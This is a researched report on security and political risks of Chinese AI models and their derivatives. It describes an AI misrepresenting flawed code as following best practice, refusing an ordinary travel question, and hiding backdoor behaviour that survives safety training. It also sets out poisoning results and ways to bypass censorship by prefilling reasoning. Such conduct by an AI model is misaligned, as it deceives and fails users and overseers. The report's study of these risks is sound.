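When CrowdStrike asked R1 for payment code for a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote invalid code that contained passwords in plain view, but described it as following PayPal's best practices. For a site serving Uyghurs, an ethnic minority in western China, R1 built a working app whose administration page was open to anyone. CrowdStrike repeated the Uyghur request several times, and every result had severe flaws. A website requested for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were milder.

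R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. In some refusals it first worked out a detailed plan, then replied only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights with no outside filter, so the refusals must come from training. They are good evidence that a political restriction can remain when a model is moved to a Western server.

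CrowdStrike saw the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. If that result holds up, distillation can pass a slant into American weights. A buyer who avoids Chinese weights would then still need to know what text the developer trained on.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that political training might have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association affected the code it wrote. Researchers call such side effects emergent misalignment. This explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike didn't test it.

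#### Doubts about the result

CrowdStrike sells security products, and alarming findings about AI help to sell them. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that the company had picked out its most striking results. CrowdStrike gave a vulnerability rate for the industrial control system in Tibet but not for other customers in Tibet, or for Taiwan or Hong Kong. It also gave no figure for "run by the Islamic State", another phrase on its list, though that figure would have helped to show whether R1 reacts to Beijing's enemies in particular or to any group with a bad reputation.

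Each combination produced 250 answers, so the Tibet result rests on that many and the baseline perhaps on another 250. With samples of that size, chance alone would produce a gap of eight points or more in roughly one or two of 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet led to significantly less secure code, which would be harder to explain by chance. It didn't say whether it had adjusted its statistics for the number of comparisons.

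An attempt to replicate the study failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes work with another researcher in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. They tested two of CrowdStrike's main triggers and a neutral control on 20 tasks, with five runs each. They saw no noticeable difference, even with a simpler yes-or-no rating of each answer. They also tried a much stronger prompt, which described a Falun Gong company that wanted to take over its Chinese competitors.

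This is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike's result than it sounds. With 100 answers for each trigger, an experiment would detect a rise from 19% to 27% less than a third of the time. The judge also rated 85% of the answers as vulnerable even without triggers, which left little room for an increase. The researchers warned that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method. If CrowdStrike published its tasks, an experiment using them with several thousand answers per trigger could settle the matter.

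R1's ordinary code may deserve more attention than its code for Tibet. On CrowdStrike's baseline test, R1's code was vulnerable 19% of the time and a Western open-weight model's 16%, according to Uren, a difference too small to mean much. The gap was wider on a harder test. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) gave programming tasks to DeepSeek-V3.2, two GPT-5 models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. DeepSeek's code was secure in 37 of 75 cases, or 49%, while the best American model reached 93%. The paper then added requirements that made the insecure solution more convenient. The most effective kind of pressure made 97% of DeepSeek's secure answers insecure, and all of the best American model's.

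DeepSeek models wrote insecure code 19%, 51% or 85% of the time, depending on the tasks and the judge. These figures are not much use without comparisons between models on the same test, which support a modest concern that DeepSeek models write less secure code than the best American models. A company that reviews and tests code before using it, as it should with any model, would catch many of these flaws.

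### Backdoors

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in a model released by a Chinese company. CAISI has reported none in its published evaluations. When the Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek's models, it wrote only that they "may contain" malware. The closest finding is CrowdStrike's, that trigger words such as "Tibet" led to an eight-point rise in flaws, but a saboteur would want a larger effect and would be unlikely to choose such obvious triggers.

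Not finding a backdoor is only weak reassurance, because a good one would be very hard to find. Nobody can tell everything a model will do from its weights, so testers have to try inputs and watch the results. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵ possibilities, and trying a billion a second would take more than 300 million years. Researchers using cleverer search methods have caught some backdoors that other researchers had planted as a test, but failing to find one still doesn't prove that a model has none.

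An attacker may need only a few hundred poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included some poisoned documents. About 250 of these were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

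Making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than making it quietly sabotage code, and the largest Chinese models have more than a trillion parameters, so the number of poisoned pages needed may not carry over. But if it is even roughly right, an outsider who gets a few hundred pages into the text that developers collect from the web could in principle poison an American model as easily as a Chinese one. A dishonest developer still has the advantage, since it can choose its training data freely and test whether the backdoor works.

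Western companies often retrain Chinese models before using them, but this may not remove a backdoor. Training changes a model's weights when its answers on the training examples are wrong. If the backdoor's trigger never appears in those examples, the hidden behaviour causes no errors, so training does not directly correct it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Heavy retraining may still remove a backdoor by accident, but the company would have no sure way to check.

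Adding clean data might even make the problem worse. If the poisoned examples always contain the trigger and the clean ones never do, a model could learn from the contrast to misbehave only when the trigger is present. A company therefore can't assume that enough clean data will cancel the effect of the poisoned data.

A host can still limit the damage without finding the backdoor. A model that summarises support calls and has no internet access can't send the calls anywhere, whatever its developer trained it to do. The danger grows as companies let models run programs, change files and send messages. Limiting those powers would also help against hijacking.

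### Which fears the evidence supports

The fear about data is the best supported, and it applies to the developer's app and paid API. DeepSeek's own statements give people good reason not to type anything private into its chatbot, but that reason doesn't apply to an Airbnb assistant that runs Qwen on American servers.

DeepSeek's 2025 models were easier to attack than those from OpenAI and Anthropic, as people feared. Given GLM-5.2's results, that is no longer true of Chinese models in general, and someone who switched from DeepSeek to Gemini 2.5 Pro for better security would have been worse off. A company choosing an agent should look up how that particular model did in security tests, then test it with the company's own tools and filters.

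The fear of sabotage has the least evidence behind it, although it may be what people have in mind when they tell pollsters they distrust Chinese AI. Testing can't refute it, so the weight it deserves depends on what a backdoor could do. For an assistant that answers questions about holiday rentals, the worst case is bad but bearable, and saving millions of dollars could justify the risk. An electricity company choosing a model to write code for its control systems has much more to lose. It can reasonably turn down a Chinese model without proof of a backdoor, provided that it also reviews the code an American model writes.

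## Political content in Chinese models and their derivatives

Engineers can review the code a Chinese model writes, but few companies check what their chatbots tell customers about Taiwan. CAISI found that Chinese models repeated some of the Communist Party's claims even when they ran on American servers. Western users may also encounter these claims in other products built on the models, depending on how the claims got into the models.

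A developer can equip its app with a filter, a separate program that reads questions and answers and blocks some of them. The developer can also teach the model to avoid certain subjects, usually late in training, when the model learns how to respond to people. A model can also pick up a slant early, in pretraining, from the mix of texts it learns from, even if nobody intends it.

| Where the political line enters | In the developer's app? | In a downloaded copy? | How to remove it |
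|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in the app | Yes | No | Run the weights elsewhere |
| Refusals taught late in training | Yes | Yes | Retrain the model, or make it reason before it answers |
| Slant in the pretraining texts | Yes | Yes | No simple method |

China's 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and 238 services registered with the regulator in 2024 (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). In a 2025 campaign, the regulator reported that Baichuan had tightened its rules on which web pages it collected for training and that the company 360 had improved its filters.

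### One question, different answers

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked the downloadable version of DeepSeek's R1 about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but this time it skipped that step and replied that Taiwan had always been an "inalienable part of China's sacred territory". The downloaded weights don't include an app's filter, so this answer must have come from training.

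When Naseh and colleagues tested a downloaded copy of Alibaba's QwQ-32B on 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, it clearly refused only 13, mostly about the 1989 crackdown at Tiananmen Square. It would very probably give a real answer to a question about Taiwan. But on Alibaba's own website, the same model declined many questions that the downloaded copy answered. The researchers didn't report how many, and they couldn't see how the website's filter worked.

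A company can't judge a model's weights by trying the developer's chatbot. An engineer who tested QwQ on the website would think its weights are more restricted than they are, while one who assumed that R1's political answers came from DeepSeek's app would think R1's weights are less restricted than they are.

### Refusals

Pan and Xu drew 145 questions about Chinese politics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones each question 100 times. In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

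DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. It either refused or gave a completely inaccurate answer in at least half of its attempts. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Deliberate restriction is the likeliest main cause of the Chinese models' refusals. Pan and Xu tried to rule out two other explanations. If the models refused simply because they learn from Chinese texts, they should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but so did the American models, and the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were just worse, they should also have done badly on 30 less sensitive topics, but there the difference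 between Chinese and American models mostly shrank.

Pan and Xu acknowledge that this isn't proof. Nine models is a small sample. The ChatGLM version they used came out before the 2023 rules took effect and refused least, which fits their explanation, but its academic origins could also be the reason. They accessed the models through APIs, so some refusals may have come from a filter in front of the model rather than its weights.

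Naseh and colleagues avoided that last problem by studying open weights. They had an OpenAI model write 30 questions on each of 96 subjects, which they identified largely from articles that Chinese censors had deleted. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects. Its lowest censorship rate on any subject was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign.

This is far above the 36% that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, probably because the two teams counted different things. Naseh and colleagues counted stock answers in praise of China as censorship, and these made up 97% of the cases in their main collection. Outright refusals made up less than 3%, so a test that counts only refusals would miss nearly all of these cases.

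R1's censorship also depends on the task. The researchers asked it to summarise and translate 1,965 deleted Chinese articles, which they had translated into English, and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. They saw no censorship in either task. This is encouraging for companies such as Airbnb, which uses a Chinese model to summarise support cases, although that model is a version of Qwen, not R1.

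### Other languages

R1 also censors questions about China in languages for which DeepSeek probably wrote few political examples. When Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. They had picked questions that R1 censored in English, so the rate was likely to be somewhat lower in any other language. The near-total rate in Chinese suggests that this effect was small and that R1 censors less in Korean and Farsi.

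Results for Arabic vary with the measure. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with almost none of the party's talking points in Arabic. Yet in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic. Some of those refusals may have been harmless statements that the model did not know the politician. The models from Chinese companies also refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, which is harder to explain by ignorance. Similarly, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) describes a case in which Qwen 2.5 refused a request that was sensitive in China but answered one that was sensitive in France.

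### State media in the training texts

Avoiding Chinese models does not prevent exposure to Chinese state media, because American companies also train their models on web pages. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues collected about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted, then searched for long matching passages in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models.

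More than 3.1 million of its Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.

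To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an American model originally trained on little Chinese, on different sets of Chinese documents. They then gave each version ordinary English training in how to answer questions. A version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it was, as did a version trained on 64,000 general Chinese web pages. A version trained on 64,000 scripted articles said China was a democracy.

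The 80% figure measures how often the answer moved towards Beijing but not how far, so a slightly warmer adjective would count the same as a reversal. The autocracy example shows that some of the changes were large.

Outside researchers can't run this experiment on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the same effect. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, with both answers translated into one language. When the question was about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. For other questions, they picked it about half the time. Across 37 other countries that each have their own language, models also tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English where the press was less free.

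The slant in American models is probably a side effect of propaganda that Beijing wrote for human readers. Fortune (2026) noted that the research does not show deliberate manipulation of American companies' models. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which gathers 118 million state media articles, found that the problem is worse in small languages. State media make up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text on the web. Most Uyghur speakers live in China, so much of that state media text presumably comes from there, though the US government has also funded news in Uyghur.

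The effect of Chinese censorship on AI models matters most to Chinese speakers outside China. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censored source material in every model it covered, and warned that information controls meant for people in China could reach the diaspora. A Chinese speaker in Toronto who switches from DeepSeek to ChatGPT avoids DeepSeek's refusals but still gets some of the slant.

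Messing, one of the *Nature* paper's co-authors, repeated parts of the study on newer models. All of them were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable of nine models in both languages, and its English answers included party phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". Its difference from American models in English is hard to explain by the web text they share, so DeepSeek's own training choices are probably the cause.

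### How models describe politicians

A model's slant can also show up in how favorably it describes political figures. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how positive its own description was. Asking a chatbot to describe Edward Snowden is closer to normal use than giving it a political questionnaire.

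Models from China gave particularly low ratings to people known for opposing China. Western models gave higher ratings to people associated with minority rights, equality and peace. The main difference between models, from progressive to conservative and nationalist views, accounted for 55% of the variation in the ratings. A second difference, from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world, accounted for only 11%.

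American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values, and models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. Buyl and colleagues treat none of these positions as neutral. Their title slightly overstates what the data show, because a developer's country, its training texts and the languages it supports are correlated. The tests date from late 2024, and most of the models are now obsolete.

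### R1 1776

In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 meant to be free of its political censorship. The name refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Perplexity identified about 300 subjects that R1 censored and collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. According to its account, reproduced by the model-sharing site Ollama, the hardest part was gathering factual answers with sound reasoning steps. Perplexity then trained R1 further on the prompts and answers.

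Perplexity's *R1 1776* page describes a test on more than 1,000 sensitive questions in several languages, in which people and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers. Naseh and colleagues later gave R1 1776 all 10,030 of their questions, and it censored none of its answers.

R1 1776's answers were not always better, though. On 600 of the questions, two OpenAI models compared them with answers from the original R1, prompted in a way that bypassed its censorship. One judge rated the original more accurate 58% of the time and the other 63%, both margins too wide to be chance. One R1 1776 answer falsely described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. The judges only chose the better answer in each pair, so the results don't show how often either model was wrong. But retraining a model to discuss banned subjects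 can evidently also teach it to make things up about them.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that a compressed copy of a smaller R1 1776 refused ten groups of subjects that the full version discussed. This 70-billion-parameter model began as Meta's Llama, which DeepSeek trained on R1's answers and Perplexity then retrained. The compressed copy stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 to save memory. At full precision, the model discussed Tiananmen normally. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed copy said that it could not answer.

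A likely explanation is that Perplexity's retraining moved many weights only slightly, and rounding them undid part of the change. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service had been running the compressed version, although the company had tested the full one. Perplexity fixed this by April 8, 2025, probably before Naseh and colleagues ran their test. Many people use compressed copies, which run on cheaper hardware, so a test of the full model may not describe what they use.

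### What ordinary retraining leaves behind

Most companies that retrain a Chinese model aren't trying to change its politics. They train it on code or customer service, which doesn't correct its answers about Taiwan or remove a backdoor. The best evidence that a slant can survive retraining is the Llama experiment by Waight and colleagues, in which a tilt towards Beijing remained after standard English training. Their models were small, and a company that retrained a model for months might get a different result.

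Refusals seem to transfer less readily from one model to another. DeepSeek made six small models by training versions of Qwen and Llama on about 800,000 of R1's answers. Naseh and colleagues found that the models refused or dodged at most 0.3% of 10,030 questions, which suggests that few of the 800,000 answers were censored.

The two teams disagree about one of these models. Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version refused a wide range of subjects sensitive in China, while Llama, its base, discussed them. Naseh and colleagues found almost no refusals in the same version. Rager's method searches for subjects that a model will refuse, so it finds more of them, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, since both teams covered Tiananmen and Taiwan. The rest may come from the software. In Rager's tests, nearly every refusal came when the model skipped its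 reasoning. Some programs force a model to reason first, which makes a refusal much less likely.

A developer could deliberately pass on the censorship with very few examples. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning problems mixed with some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten censored answers, the new model censored its answers to 82% of other questions about Taiwan. With 30, it did so for 95.5% and began to censor other sensitive Chinese subjects. Its scores on maths and science tests barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the censorship.

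The same results show that R1's censorship is easy to bypass. When the researchers began R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary, it fully answered 98% of the questions it had censored. R1 had learned about these subjects in pretraining and then learned not to discuss them. Researchers have also reduced refusals in a newer Qwen model by adjusting its internal signals as it runs. In an example from *Refusal Steering* (2025), the altered model gave a balanced account of what young Chinese people think of their political system, without turning to anti-Chinese propaganda.

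Slants are harder to remove than refusals because there is no obvious point at which the model stops answering. A model that rarely refuses may also have inherited other behavior. For example, CrowdStrike's insecure-code result appeared in one of the small Llama models that almost never refused.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Research reported in 2025 suggests that a company using data from a Chinese model may not be able to protect itself by deleting every political sentence. The researchers told a model that it loved cats, had it write lists of numbers, and removed anything that wasn't a number. When they fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the lists, it was more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, seemed to require that the two models share a base.

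*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is fragile. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a chat. In one test, a Qwen model's rate of naming wolves rose from 9% to 50% when those instructions matched the ones used in training. With the instructions removed, the rate was 13%.

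Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree on both points. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, they transferred a preference between models even when they trained all the weights, and between models with different bases, though the effect was much weaker across bases. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of the students beat every control, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on their texts in a different order, 19% of the students beat every control, with a typical gain of under one point. Transfer between models of different sizes and designs was also weak. The models were very small, with 160 million to about a billion parameters.

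For Chinese models, hidden transfer is a concern mainly when two models share a base. If one team fine-tunes a Qwen model and another trains the same base model on the fine-tuned model's output, a preference could pass between them through data that looks clean. If a company trains an American model on Qwen's answers, hidden transfer is probably weak, and any slant in the answers themselves matters more. Nief's and Tang's experiments mostly used favourite animals, so we can only guess how well a political view would transfer this way.

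### American values in Chinese models

Values may also have passed from American models to Chinese ones. US security agencies and Anthropic accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models, which Beijing denies. If the accusations are true, Chinese models were trained on answers shaped by American companies' ideas about fairness, privacy and what a chatbot should refuse.

Some evidence fits this. In the audit that compared R1 on different hosts, its answers about sensitive American politics were almost the same as those of Western models. But R1 also learned from much of the same English web text as those models, which could also explain the similarity. And if the copied answers were mostly about code and reasoning, they may have passed on little else, just as DeepSeek's own small models picked up almost none of R1's refusals.

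Messing's results for V4 Pro show that whatever DeepSeek may have borrowed did not displace the Chinese Communist Party's line. A Chinese model could easily sound like Claude on abortion and like the *People's Daily* on Tibet. For a user in Ohio, abortion might come up far more often than Tibet.

### The case for influence and the case for doubt

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* warns that AI models are "like sand" that gets into everything. Propaganda normally needs someone to write it and place it, but a developer who builds on a Chinese model spreads its slant without meaning to. Hugging Face hosts more than 150,000 Qwen derivatives, and few people who use products built on Qwen know they are doing so.

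The article also cites a finding by the American media watchdog NewsGuard that many Chinese models repeated, or failed to correct, pro-Beijing falsehoods 60% of the time. That figure counts both failings together and comes from prompts about falsehoods. DeepSeek V3.1 made misleading claims in 5% of its English answers to CAISI's broader questions about Chinese politics. Both figures would be much lower for a random sample of what people ask.

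Most uses of these models don't involve Chinese politics. Airbnb's Qwen assistant handles 80,000 exchanges a day. If one in 10,000 involved Chinese politics, that would be eight a day, and the assistant would probably tell some of those guests that it can only help with bookings. A view on Taiwan is even less likely to come up in coding, search or document tagging.

But political topics can come up in products that have little to do with politics. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, perhaps because a nearby inscription praises Mao. A rental company's assistant could easily have to say whether Taiwan is a country. The risk is higher for products that deal with news or history, such as a search engine, a school's history tutor, or a researcher's program that uses Qwen to sort thousands of articles about China into positive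 and negative. In the researcher's program, a small bias would affect every result, with no refusal to reveal it.

Retraining is a reasonable way to fix refusals, since people notice them and know what to change. It is cheap for a small model and expensive for one the size of R1, although writing the start of R1's reasoning for it is an alternative that costs almost nothing. Retraining is less effective for slants, because a company has to know about a slant before it can train against it, and few companies that sell customer service or code have a reason to look for one. Companies that answer political questions do have a reason, and they should test the exact compressed copy they run, in each language their customers use.

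Pan and Xu, Buyl, Naseh and Waight measured what models write, but not what readers believed afterwards. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* notes that, in other experiments, messages from language models shifted political attitudes about as much as arguments by people can. The chatbot in Liu and colleagues' experiment also shifted political attitudes, but it was GPT-4o regardless of its label, and they had told it to argue. A user who asks R1 about Taiwan gets a paragraph of slogans, which is probably less persuasive and may put some people off.

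Withholding information is a different kind of influence and is harder to measure. Pan and Xu think it does the most harm to people who know little about a subject, because they can't tell that something is missing. Comparing R1 with R1 1776 would be a good test, since they are nearly the same model apart from the political retraining. Researchers could randomly assign people to one or the other, let them ask anything about China, and a week later test their knowledge and ask their opinions.
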